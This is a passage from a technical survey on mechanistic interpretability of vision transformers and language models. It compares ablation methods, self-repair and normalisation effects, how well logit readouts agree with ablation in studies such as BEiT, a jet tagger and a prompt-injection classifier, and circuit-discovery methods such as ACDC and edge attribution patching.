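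| Mean | 5, the average over the dataset | −1 | the average may be unlike the head's output on any real image |
| Resample | 6 or 4, the output on a random image | 0 or −2 | can insert evidence for another class, and varies from draw to draw |
| Optimal | a constant fitted to preserve the model's output | depends on the later layers | needs training |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish the information about the input that an ablation deletes from the false information it can insert, which they call spoofing. Replacing the 6 with a 4 removes evidence for a zebra and adds evidence for a horse. If the outputs of other heads still indicate stripes, the later layers receive a combination that no training image produced. Replacing the entry with zero can be just as misleading if those layers rely on it always being around 5.

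Optimal ablation is their attempt to keep spoofing to a minimum. It fixes the component at the constant that changes the model's output least:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x),\, M(x))\big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the normal output on input $x$, $M_a(x)$ is the output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. In practice, one starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is only a mixture of constants, and none of them beats the best one.

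Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2, using sentences that the model has to complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Optimal ablation does the least damage by definition, but its fitted constant contains no more information about the input than the other replacements do. The extra damage from the other methods must therefore come from spoofing, which accounts for most of the damage from zero ablation on this task.

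The choice of ablation method also changes which components look important. Li and Janson compared other methods with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matched sentence with different names. The counterfactual ranking of components had a correlation of 0.91 with the optimal ablation ranking, about 0.83 with the mean and resample ablation rankings, and only 0.59 with the zero ablation ranking.

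All of these methods except zero ablation depend on the dataset. If the dataset contained only zebras and the head always wrote 6, mean, resample and optimal ablation would have no effect. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, make this point about mean and resample ablation, which remove only what varies between inputs. Their example is a tiny transformer whose weights implement a known program, which outputs, at each position in a text, the share of characters so far that are an "x". One connection matters only because it carries the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary under resample ablation, which leaves the positions intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys them.

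A ViT has the same kind of constant information in its position embeddings and in the class token's starting vector. Mean or resample ablation of the class token before block 1 can't change anything, since the vector is identical for all images, even if the network needs that vector.

Miller and colleagues also retested a published circuit in GPT-2, a subset of components said to perform the name task. The original researchers had mean-ablated everything outside the circuit and found that the circuit still produced 87% of the full model's logit difference between the right and wrong names. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating individual connections at specific token positions, instead of whole components, gave a median score well above 100%. Computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave much higher scores than dividing the circuit's average logit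 difference by the full model's.

Results are not always this sensitive to the type of ablation. *Successor Heads* (2023) studied language-model heads that continue ordered sequences such as the days of the week. It attributed 27% of cases to this behaviour with mean ablation and 30% with resample ablation.

### Noise, blurred and inpainted images

With text, a researcher can get replacement activations by running the model on the same sentence with one name changed. An image has no single token to swap, so the researcher has to alter the picture, run the model on it, and insert the resulting activations into the run on the original.

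Pure Gaussian noise lacks everything that photographs have in common, so using it as the replacement removes much more than the class. It has the same drawback in the Diffusion Steering Lens. A classifier trained on photographs may also respond to noise with activations that no photograph produces. Adding weaker noise to the photograph partly avoids these problems but may leave the object recognisable.

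Blurring has that problem too. It removes fine detail but keeps the layout and colours, and ViTs can tolerate a good deal of blur. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) tested ViTs on 15 kinds of image damage, including noise and blur, at five severities in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. With enough pre-training data, the ViTs were generally at least as robust as ResNets of similar size. In Gao's experiments, the original ViT-B/16 still classified 64.9% of blurred images correctly. Activations from images blurred that much would often still contain the right class, so a head that detects zebras could look unimportant because its replacement also indicates a zebra. Blurring is more useful for finding which heads depend on fine detail.

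Inpainting erases the object and fills the gap with plausible scenery. This is the closest image equivalent to changing one name in a sentence. Vi-CD, an automated circuit search for vision models, uses inpainted inputs. But the class can still be inferred from the scenery. In experiments by Vilas and colleagues, the object's class ranked first in 38.68% of background patches after the object's patches were removed. The inpainting model might also replace a zebra with an antelope, and the ablation would then measure what distinguishes the two animals.

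One can check any of these replacements by running the unmodified model on the altered image. If "zebra" leads "horse" by 3.0 on the photograph and by 2.0 on the blurred copy, then replacing every component's output at once lowers the lead by exactly 1.0, because the model is then processing the blurred copy. An ablation study with those replacements can therefore account for only 1.0 of the original 3.0 lead.

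### A worked example of direct and total effects

Take a photograph on which "zebra" leads "horse" by 3.0, and ignore normalisation. Head A contributes 2.0 of this lead directly and the rest of the network contributes 0.5. A later head B contributes the remaining 0.5, but its contribution depends on A:

$$B = 1.7 - 0.6A = 1.7 - 1.2 = 0.5.$$

Setting A's contribution to zero raises B's to 1.7, so the lead becomes $0 + 1.7 + 0.5 = 2.2$. The lead falls by only 0.8, although A had contributed 2.0.

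McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define the relevant quantities with the tools of causal inference. The total effect is the change in the output when one alters a component and lets everything after it respond. For the direct effect, one alters the component's contribution but holds all the others at their original values. For the indirect effect, one keeps the component's own contribution and gives the later components the values they would take without it. Removing A gives

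$$\underbrace{-0.8}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-2.0}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{1.2}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

The two parts add up exactly because the residual stream is a sum and the example ignores normalisation. Direct logit attribution gives only the direct part.

An early head E writes nothing in the direction of either class, but A depends on it. Without E, A's contribution falls to 0.4, B's rises to $1.7 - 0.24 = 1.46$, and the lead becomes $0.4 + 1.46 + 0.5 = 2.36$. Removing E therefore lowers the lead by 0.64, entirely through its effect on later heads.

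| Head | Direct contribution | Loss when removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 0 | 0.64 |

The readout ranks B above E, but ablation ranks E above B. The losses also aren't additive. Removing A and B together causes a loss of 2.5, almost twice the sum of their separate losses, because B can no longer compensate for A's removal. If E acts only through A, removing A and E together causes a loss of 0.8, the same as removing A alone.

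Heads like E are probably common in ViTs, because what a component writes into the patch tokens can reach the output only through a later attention layer. The patch readout therefore doesn't measure a direct contribution, even though it uses the same output head.

In the ViT-B/16 that Vilas and colleagues studied, the correct class ranks first in the readouts of 67% of patch tokens after the last block. Yet *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), which dropped part of the features at different depths, notes that ablating such tokens has no effect on a standard ViT classifier.

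### Self-repair in language models

The formula for B fits two mechanisms. B may always cancel 60% of what A writes, so that A's net contribution to the normal run is only 0.8 and the readout of 2.0 overstates it. Alternatively, B may be a backup that contributes more only when A's contribution is missing. A then supplies the full 2.0 in the normal run, and ablation understates it. Halving A's output would distinguish these mechanisms. B would rise to 1.1 if it cancels a fixed share, but would stay at 0.5 if it is a backup that switches on only when A is almost absent.

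McGrath and colleagues found evidence that later layers can partly compensate for an ablated layer in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a certain athlete plays. For each layer, they compared its direct contribution to the model's top answer with the effect of resample ablation. Ablation had the smaller effect for most prompts and layers, even though it can also disrupt later layers. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they call the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers that had been lowering the top answer's logit also lowered it less. For ablations at middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

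How closely the two measures matched depended on depth. Like head E, the early layers had large total effects when ablated but contributed almost nothing directly. The last layers' effects were almost entirely direct, because few components come after them. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so learning to cope with dropout can't explain the compensation.

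Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total change after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. For head A, this is $-0.8 - (-2.0) = 1.2$. In Pythia-1B, tested on a million tokens, many heads were partly repaired on average, but the amount varied enormously between tokens. Sometimes there was hardly any repair, and sometimes the later components overcompensated so much that removing a useful head improved the prediction. Part of the repair came from a few neurons in late MLP layers that had been cancelling the head's output, and different prompts involved different neurons.

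Rushing and Nanda think that searches for circuits can work even when other components partly compensate for an ablated one. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they should still stand out when this self-repair hides a large part of their effect. The search is more likely to misjudge components near the cut-off, because self-repair is stronger for some components than for others.

Cancellation also happens without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven language-model families it was negative, about −0.2 on average, so each layer partly reversed the previous one. When they changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. This behaviour is closer to constant cancellation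 than to a backup.

This cancellation pattern may not carry over to images. GPT-2 and the Phi models didn't show it, and Patrawala and colleagues cite work by Jiang and colleagues (2025) that found positive similarity between layer contributions in ViTs. That makes routine cancellation between whole layers less likely in ViTs. A single head could still cancel what an earlier head wrote about one class without much changing a similarity averaged over whole layers.

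### Repair by normalisation

Some repair requires no response from any head or MLP layer, because an ablation that shrinks the divisor in the final normalisation enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head with no components after it:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose the logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If the divisor shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the first term is $+0.2$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A change of just 2% in the scale hides well over a third of the head's contribution, because it applies to the whole logit.

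For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation divisor shrank on most of the tokens where the head contributed most: 90.66% with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across models, normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution. This is a rough estimate, and the figure for each token was capped between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating.

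Of the kinds of repair, this one is the most likely to occur in ViTs, which have the same normalisation before the output head. Holding the divisor at its original value during the ablation removes it. Rushing and Nanda recommend either doing this or avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the scale most.

They suspect that other cases of self-repair may also be side effects of forcing the network into a state that no input could produce. The network never encountered such states in training, so its response to them may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

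### Removing heads and layers from vision transformers

Two searches of preprints turned up no direct measurement of self-repair in a ViT, but a more thorough search might find one. The closest result is from Gandelsman and colleagues, who found that ablating CLIP's neurons gave different results from removing only their second-order effects, and attributed the difference to self-repair. One could measure self-repair for a head by recording every component's direct contribution to the class token before and after ablating that head.

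Many studies have instead removed parts of ViTs and measured accuracy. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that accuracy stays high without 30% to 50% of the heads or MLP neurons. Redundancy can produce this robustness without any repair. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that if two components do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large effect.

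Redundant heads are especially easy to mistake for unimportant ones when ablation is measured by accuracy. If two heads each add 2 to the zebra logit's lead and the rest of the network subtracts 1, the lead is 3 with both heads, 1 with either one and −1 with neither. Removing either head alone doesn't change accuracy, so neither seems to matter. But each removal lowers the logit difference by 2, which matches the readout. Comparisons between readouts and ablation should therefore use logits wherever possible.

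Removing a head can improve a model's performance. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) ablated each of the 144 heads in a CLIP ViT-B one at a time and tested the model on matching images with texts. The best single removal raised average recall by up to 1.2%. The best of 144 results could be partly due to chance, but removing all the apparently harmful heads together improved performance further on several test subsets. So some heads may have a clear readout and still hurt the model on a particular task.

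The results of removing whole layers seem contradictory at first. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that removing any single block except the first from a trained ViT doesn't reduce accuracy substantially. Belrose and colleagues later saw the same pattern in language models, where only the first layer was crucial. But when Viespoli and Nanni (2026) removed one block from ViT-Base in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, accuracy fell by 7 points from 80.3%, and removing four blocks reduced it to 3.3%. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) also found that randomly removing a third of the blocks brought ViT-B's accuracy close to zero, while ViT-L's stayed at around 75%.

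Size and training account for some of the difference. In the 2021 study, smaller models and models with more pre-training data were more fragile. The ViT-Base in the 2026 study is small and was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. DeiT-Base has the same architecture but was trained only on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and it tolerated about twice as many removals. The giant version of DINOv2, by contrast, kept 98.4% of its accuracy without 10 of its 40 blocks.

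The way Viespoli and Nanni chose which blocks to remove may also have contributed to ViT-Base's losses. They removed the blocks whose output was most similar to their input, measured by cosine similarity averaged over all tokens. The class token is only one of ViT-Base's 197 tokens, so it hardly affects the average. Bhojanapalli's team had found that late blocks change the patch tokens little but the class token a lot. A block can therefore appear to do almost nothing by this score while it writes the information that the output head uses. The score measures change across the whole residual stream and, like a readout, can miss what matters for the answer.

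Removing ten whole blocks from DINOv2 left 98.4% of its accuracy, but removing ten attention layers left only 83.7%, and removing ten MLP layers left 89.5%. Removing both halves of a block thus did less harm than removing one. Viespoli and Nanni ranked blocks, attention layers and MLP layers separately, so the three tests may have affected different blocks. But one would also expect this result if an MLP layer depends on the attention layer just before it. Without that attention layer, the MLP layer receives an input unlike any in training and may add a misleading vector to the stream. Removing the whole block prevents this because it removes the MLP layer too.

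## Tests of readouts against ablation

Only a few studies have compared a readout with an intervention on the same vision transformer, and most of them cover a handful of images or heads. Takatsuki's team ran two such tests for the Diffusion Steering Lens (DSL), which turns one head's direct contribution into a picture. Both tests used CLIP ViT-bigG/14, which has 768 heads.

### Pictures of heads and the effect of removing them

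The first experiment in *Decoding Vision Transformers* tests whether a head matters more when its picture resembles the photograph. For each head, the team measured the cosine similarity between the photograph and the head's picture in the encoder's output space. They then ablated the head and measured how similar the encoder's new output was to the original. Ablating heads whose DSL pictures closely resembled the photograph tended to change the output more, though for some of these heads the change was very small. The relationship was weaker with the plain Diffusion Lens.

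The evidence for this is a scatter plot without a correlation coefficient. The whole study uses eight ImageNet images. The plot's caption refers to the flower overlay from the second experiment, so the result may come from one kind of altered image.

Takatsuki's team suggests that the exceptions reflect the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for an ablated one. This explanation works only if the later layers' outputs were recomputed after the ablation, which the paper doesn't state. If they were, the experiment compares a picture of a layer's direct contribution with the total effect of ablating that layer.

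The size of the contributions offers a simpler explanation. Ablation depends strongly on how much a head adds, whereas a DSL picture mostly shows the direction in which it writes. Suppose the output vector has length 1 and the head's contribution has length $s$ and cosine $c$ with the output. If everything else stays fixed and we ignore normalisation, the similarity after removing the contribution is

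$$\frac{1 - sc}{\sqrt{1 - 2sc + s^2}}.$$

The table shows how far this falls below 1.

| Cosine between contribution and output | Loss when $s = 0.1$ | Loss when $s = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.044 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Tripling the length of the contribution raises the loss roughly tenfold. As its direction gets closer to the output's, the loss barely changes at first and then falls. Removing a contribution that points in exactly the same direction as the output has no effect, because cosine similarity ignores length.

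This fits poorly with the team's hypothesis. If DSL pictures are accurate, the heads with the most faithful pictures are those whose contributions point most nearly in the output's direction. Removing one of these heads should therefore change the cosine less than removing another head of equal strength. The positive relationship in the plot probably comes from indirect effects, or from heads with recognisable pictures also making larger contributions. The second is plausible because DSL leaves more of the noise run in the pictures of weak heads. In that case, the length of each head's contribution might predict the ablation effect just as well, without any diffusion model.

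What replaced the ablated outputs also matters, but the paper doesn't specify it. DSL subtracts the head's output on noise, so the matching ablation would insert that output rather than zero or an average.

### Removing an overlay

The second experiment tests a more specific prediction. Takatsuki's team added a synthetic object, such as a flower, to ImageNet photographs and made a DSL picture for each head. They used LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model, to classify whether the main subject of each picture was clearly a flower. They then ablated the heads whose pictures met this test, one after another, from the last layer to the first. If the pictures are accurate, the encoder's output should move towards its output for the photograph without the flower.

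The ablation did have this effect, and the effect was larger than when the team ablated random heads. The supplement to *Decoding Vision Transformers* repeats the comparison with overlays of a clock, a car, a Santa and a fence, and the paper reports similar results.

The random heads are a fair control in one respect, because each of the 50 draws takes as many heads from each layer as the DSL selection does. But the team drew only from heads with a "no", which makes the random baseline easier to beat. If 6 of the 16 heads in a layer show the flower, for example, six heads drawn from the whole layer would include 2.25 of them on average, while the team's draws include none. If more than eight heads in a layer show the flower, too few others remain to match their number.

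A "no" can also mean that the picture has no recognisable subject, which may happen with weak heads. The random selections might therefore have contained weaker heads than the DSL selection. That can't explain the whole result, because removing strong heads that carry the rest of the photograph would normally move the output away from the target. Removing the DSL selection moved it closer, so the pictures must have identified at least some of the heads that carry the overlay.

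The other comparison is with what the paper calls an "ACDC-like" choice. It selects a head for ablation if removing it brings the output closer to the target without reducing similarity to the starting output by more than a set threshold. ACDC is an automated circuit search that removes connections between components when doing so barely changes a behaviour. The baseline also applies a threshold step by step, but it removes whole heads, and only when this moves the output toward the target.

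Choosing one head at a time doesn't guarantee the best set, though *Decoding Vision Transformers* describes this choice as theoretically optimal. Suppose the similarity to the target is 0.70, and removing either head A or head B lowers it to 0.69 because the other compensates, while removing both raises it to 0.80. The greedy procedure would keep both heads. A method that nearly matches the greedy procedure may therefore not come close to the best possible selection.

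The comparison is still demanding, because the greedy procedure uses the target output and the result of every ablation. DSL uses only the images, yet its curve almost overlaps the greedy one. This is probably the best evidence from tests on ViTs that a readout of single heads can predict the effect of ablating them.

The order of removal may have contributed to the agreement. The procedure removes the later heads that show the flower before it reaches an early head. Less of the early head's information about the flower can then reach the output indirectly, so its total effect is closer to its direct effect. In the first experiment, every later head is still in place. The agreement may also be weaker for features less obvious than a large added object. Takatsuki's team acknowledges that early layers are difficult to visualise, so the second experiment gives less information about them.

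### Removing patches in order of importance

For patch tokens, the corresponding test removes patches in order of their scores and measures how quickly accuracy falls. Vilas and colleagues did this with a score that combines the logit lens with a gradient. In each block, they apply the output head to the class token just after the attention layer and compute the cross-entropy loss $\ell$ for a chosen class $c$. A patch's score in an attention head is $-\partial \ell/\partial a_i$, where $a_i$ is the class token's attention weight on patch $i$. This estimates how much the loss would fall if that weight increased slightly.

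Without the final normalisation, which their formula also omits, this works out as

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_i} = \Big(w_c - \sum_k p_k w_k\Big)\cdot W^h z_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is the normalised state of the patch entering the layer, $W^h$ is the attention head's combined value and output matrix, and $p_k$ is the probability that the lens assigns to class $k$. The bracketed term is the correct class's row of the output head minus a weighted average of all the rows.

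Unlike the plain patch readout, the score passes the patch through the matrices that carry information to the class token before comparing it with the classes. It might therefore still work in models whose plain patch readout is inverted, though nobody seems to have tested this. Gandelsman's patch decomposition for CLIP uses the same step but also includes the attention weight. The score leaves that weight out, so a patch can score highly even if the class token doesn't attend to it.

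Summing the scores over all blocks and heads gives one ranking of the patches. Vilas and colleagues tested it on ViT-B/32 and compared it with an established method by Chefer and colleagues for tracing a prediction back to the image. They removed more and more patches and computed the area under the accuracy curve:

| Order of removal | Gradient score | Chefer's method | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
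| Least important first | 83.63% | 84.54% | higher |
| Most important first | 41.28% | 39.29% | lower |

Both orders did significantly better than random removal. The gradient score was slightly worse than Chefer's method in both tests, although Vilas and colleagues describe the results as similar. When they removed the least important patches first, ViT-B/32 kept or even improved its accuracy with up to 60% of the patches gone. If they computed the scores for the correct class, the ranking used the label, which the model doesn't have. Removal would then tend to start with patches that support wrong classes, which could explain the improvement.

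Vilas and colleagues then repeated the tests with linear probes, training a separate classifier for every token position and layer on ten images per class. In some of the inner layers, the probes identified the class more accurately than the logit lens did. But when they removed patches in order of the probes' scores, the scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered.

This comparison changes both the classifier and the quantity measured. The probe scores use a probe instead of the output head, and they measure what a patch contains, while the gradient measures what the class token would gain from it. A gradient estimates the effect of a very small intervention, so it should agree better with removal than an ordinary readout does. To test whether the output head itself predicts the effect of removal better than a probe, one could rank the patches by plain class identifiability,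 or put the probe's weights into the gradient formula in place of the output head's.

Removing patches from the input also can't test the scores of a single block, because it removes the information in those pixels from every block. One could instead stop the class token from attending to the chosen patches in that block alone. The two methods differ most clearly in late layers, where a patch's token may hold information from elsewhere in the image.

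### The cat–dog head

In the experiment with the tabby cat and the Border collie, Joseph switched the prediction from cat to dog by patching only the weighted average of value vectors that the class token receives in head 4 of layer 11, before the output matrix. The head's attention pattern indicated that the class token had been receiving information from image patches on the cat's ears and face.

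This head is in the last block if the layer numbers start at 0, as they do in the library Prisma builds on, and the model has the usual 12 blocks. Only that block's MLP layer would then come between the head and the final normalisation, so the head's direct and total effects should be close. This makes it one of the easiest places for a readout to agree with an intervention.

The switch is also weak evidence of the head's strength unless the original margin is known. If "tabby cat" leads by 0.2 in an image that contains both animals, changing the difference by 0.3 is enough to reverse the answer, but it would not be enough in a photograph where the cat leads by 5. Joseph calls this component the "Cat-Dog Decider Head" based on one example, and leaves the full circuit for further work.

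### A small readout and a large effect in BEiT

A test on BEiT, another kind of ViT, shows a clearer disagreement between the readout and ablation. BEiT learns to fill in hidden patches by choosing from a fixed set of visual tokens, its codebook. Training therefore fits its output head to the final states of hidden patches, so the patch readout is better justified than in an ordinary classifier.

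Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, generated 10,000 images of darts, four-sided shapes with a notch, and hid the patches covering the notch. BEiT reliably filled in the notch to make a triangle instead of restoring it. To find out why, they projected each head's output onto the codebook and subtracted the score for white background tokens from the score for black shape tokens, so a positive difference means that the head pushes the prediction toward the triangle.

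In the residual stream, the median difference stayed near zero until the last layer. Most early heads showed hardly any preference. Head 9 of the first layer (L0H9) consistently favoured the triangle, but its contribution was too small to decide the outcome on its own. When Arnold and Gröbner multiplied this head's output by 0.3, BEiT's predictions crossed the boundary towards restoring the notch.

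The readout had the right sign but greatly understated the head's importance. One possible reason is that L0H9 is in the first layer, so later layers can amplify what it writes, much as the early head E in the worked example affected the answer only through heads A and B. Another is that the output head reads first-layer outputs poorly. Arnold and Gröbner favour amplification, calling the head a seed that tips the later competition towards the triangle.

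The study overstates its result by calling it proof that the head governs the preference. Weakening a first-layer head changes the input to every later layer, so weakening a different first-layer head might have produced a similar shift. The study tried several heads with factors from −2 to +2 but describes the result only for L0H9. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) uses a control that would help here. In addition to the suspected heads, it ablates the same number of random heads from the same layers, repeating the draw ten times.

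Another prediction from the readout would be easy to check. In the readout, head L9H6 pushes toward restoring the notch, so weakening that head should shift BEiT's output further toward the triangle. If it did, the readout would have correctly predicted two effects in opposite directions, which a general disturbance of the network couldn't easily explain.

### A classifier of particle jets

The most detailed comparison outside ViTs is *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026), which applies the logit lens, trained probes and zero ablation to one small Particle Transformer. The model predicts whether a jet, a spray of particles from a collision, came from a top quark. Each particle is a token. Four layers process the particles, and two more collect the result in a class token.

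The table shows how separable the two kinds of jet are at each stage. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen top-quark jet scores higher than a randomly chosen background jet, so 0.5 is chance. For the particle layers, Rai and Ganguly averaged the particle tokens before applying the lens or the probe.

| State | Logit lens | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 0.575 | 0.918 |
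| After particle layer 1 | 0.366 | 0.971 |
| After particle layer 2 | 0.541 | 0.974 |
| After particle layer 3 | 0.801 | 0.976 |
| After particle layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.977 |
| After class layer 1 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| After class layer 2 | 0.979 | 0.978 |

The probe finds nearly all the information after the first particle layer, although the lens suggests that the first class layer makes the decision. Rai and Ganguly conclude that the class layer mainly turns existing information into coordinates that the output head can use. Where the lens's AUC is 0.111, reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.889. The state there contains the answer with the wrong sign, as with inverted patch maps in CLIP, and in both cases the output head was never trained on those tokens.

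Ablation also points to the early layers. When Rai and Ganguly set each of the 16 particle-layer heads to zero in turn, five of the six most important ones were in the first two layers. In the third layer, three of the four heads had no significant effect, although the lens's AUC rises there from 0.541 to 0.801. An improvement in the lens reading is therefore a poor guide to which heads the model needs. (The layer's MLP could be responsible for the rise, since they ablated only heads.)

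With only the six most important heads left in the particle layers, the AUC was 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full model. Random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, but 8 of the 200 random sets did at least as well as the chosen six.

Rai and Ganguly also patched activations from normal jets into runs on scrambled ones and divided the effect by the difference between the two runs. That difference averaged only 0.068, and the scrambled jets looked slightly more like top quarks than the originals. Dividing by such a small number produces large values, including 4.25 for one head, that are hard to interpret and are weaker causal evidence than they appear.

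The reported stability is puzzling too. Rai and Ganguly say that the same six heads ranked highest in all five training runs, which used different random seeds. A head's number is arbitrary because swapping two heads within a layer gives an equivalent network. There is therefore no obvious reason for head 1 to take the same role each time. It would be worth checking whether the runs began from the same weights.

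### Choosing heads in text models

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) tested directly whether a logit readout picks the heads that matter. They used a DeBERTa text classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning text written to hijack a language model. They selected six heads that dominate when the classifier correctly detects an attack, and six that dominate when it correctly passes a harmless prompt. They made each selection in three ways: by the head's projection onto the logits, by the size of its contribution to the residual stream, and by the product of the two.

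| Heads ablated | Selected by | Fewer attacks detected | Fewer harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack heads | combined score | 257 | −50 |
| Attack heads | projection | 161 | −32 |
| Attack heads | size | 117 | −8 |
| Harmless-prompt heads | combined score | 138 | 9 |
| Harmless-prompt heads | projection | 273 | −47 |
| Harmless-prompt heads | size | 130 | 8 |

Negative numbers mean that the classifier improved. For the attack heads, ablating those chosen by the combined score did the most damage, and it impaired attack detection, as expected. For the harmless-prompt heads, ablating those chosen by projection alone did the most damage, but this also impaired attack detection. The classifier missed 273 more attacks and passed 47 more harmless prompts. The other two selections barely affected results on the roughly 20,000 harmless prompts. Bouger and colleagues conclude that combining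 the two criteria causes the largest loss, but this holds only for the attack heads.

A likely reason is that a head can push either way depending on the input. When positive and negative cases are averaged separately among correctly passed prompts, head 6 of the last layer has both the highest average score towards "attack" and the strongest average score towards "harmless". Ablating the head removes both effects. The effects are also small, since 273 is under 3% of the roughly 10,000 attacks. Without a comparison to randomly chosen heads, it isn't clear how much the selection matters. Bouger and colleagues suspect that redundancy hides part of each head's effect.

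Readouts of language-model heads also give mixed results. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks heads by how directly their output raises the answer's logit and then mean-ablates the highest-ranked ones. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating a small number of heads did more damage when they were chosen by this ranking than by attention alone, but the attention ranking did better when the number was large. Adding a tuned lens narrowed the gap for large sets but worsened the choices for small ones.

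In the smaller Gemma-3-12B, the direct ranking also flagged several first-layer heads that a causal method did not. The readout made the opposite error in BEiT, where it made an important first-layer head look minor. Giving early heads more or less weight is therefore not enough to correct for depth.

When many heads perform the same function, ablating them one at a time can fail to rank them usefully. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that many heads transfer image information to text. It therefore estimates each head's contribution by ablating 75% of the heads at a time, so that fewer remain to compensate for those removed. The method needed fewer heads to reach the same faithfulness with ablation ratios above 50% than with lower ratios.

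The same approach could improve the comparison on ViTs. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* measured how retrieval changes when each of CLIP's 144 heads is ablated. Plotting those changes against the heads' direct contributions to the same retrieval scores would compare the two methods across a whole encoder. Repeating the ablations on large groups of heads would show how many of the disagreements come from redundancy.

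## Automated circuit discovery and what a readout can see of a circuit

Ablating a head shows whether the model needs it, but not which later components use its output. Circuit discovery addresses this by testing connections instead of components. Every head and MLP layer in a ViT reads the residual stream, so it receives the output of every earlier component. The connection from an earlier component to a later one is called an edge. A circuit is a small set of edges with which the model can still perform a task when all other edges are disabled. Direct logit attribution scores only the edges that end at the output, so it can confirm or contradict only part of a circuit.

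### Removing edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) to automate this search in language models. ACDC needs pairs of inputs, one that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that doesn't. For example, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and the corrupted sentences don't favour any number over another.

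To remove the edge from one component to another, ACDC gives the receiver the sender's output on the corrupted input. Every other component still gets the sender's normal output, so this is a narrower change than ablating the sender. The search runs from the output back to the input:

1. Remove one of the edges that end at the output and run the model.
2. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's probabilities and the new ones.
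3. If the divergence has grown by less than a set threshold, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. After testing all the edges that end at the output, do the same for each earlier component.

On the number task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. It's less reliable elsewhere. All the search methods that Conmy and colleagues tested were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted inputs. On two tiny transformers that implement known programs, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

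In one case, the order in which ACDC tested the edges also changed the result. Redundancy can cause this. Suppose that heads A and B both detect stripes and a later MLP layer needs the signal from only one of them. If ACDC tests A's edge first, removing it changes nothing, so ACDC discards it and must then keep B's. If ACDC tests B's edge first, it keeps A's instead, and the resulting circuit works just as well. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines circuits as the minimal subgraphs responsible for a task, and in this example two subgraphs fit that definition.

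### Estimating the effects with gradients

ACDC has to run the model for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replace these runs with an estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP). If an edge carries the vector $e_{\mathrm{clean}}$ on the normal input and $e_{\mathrm{corr}}$ on the corrupted one, its score is

$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\mathrm{corr}} - e_{\mathrm{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\mathrm{clean}}},$$

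where $L$ is a measure of performance such as a logit difference. Two forward passes supply the vectors and one backward pass supplies all the gradients, however many edges there are. EAP then keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. KL divergence from the full model can't serve as $L$, because it is at its minimum when nothing has been removed and its gradient there is zero.

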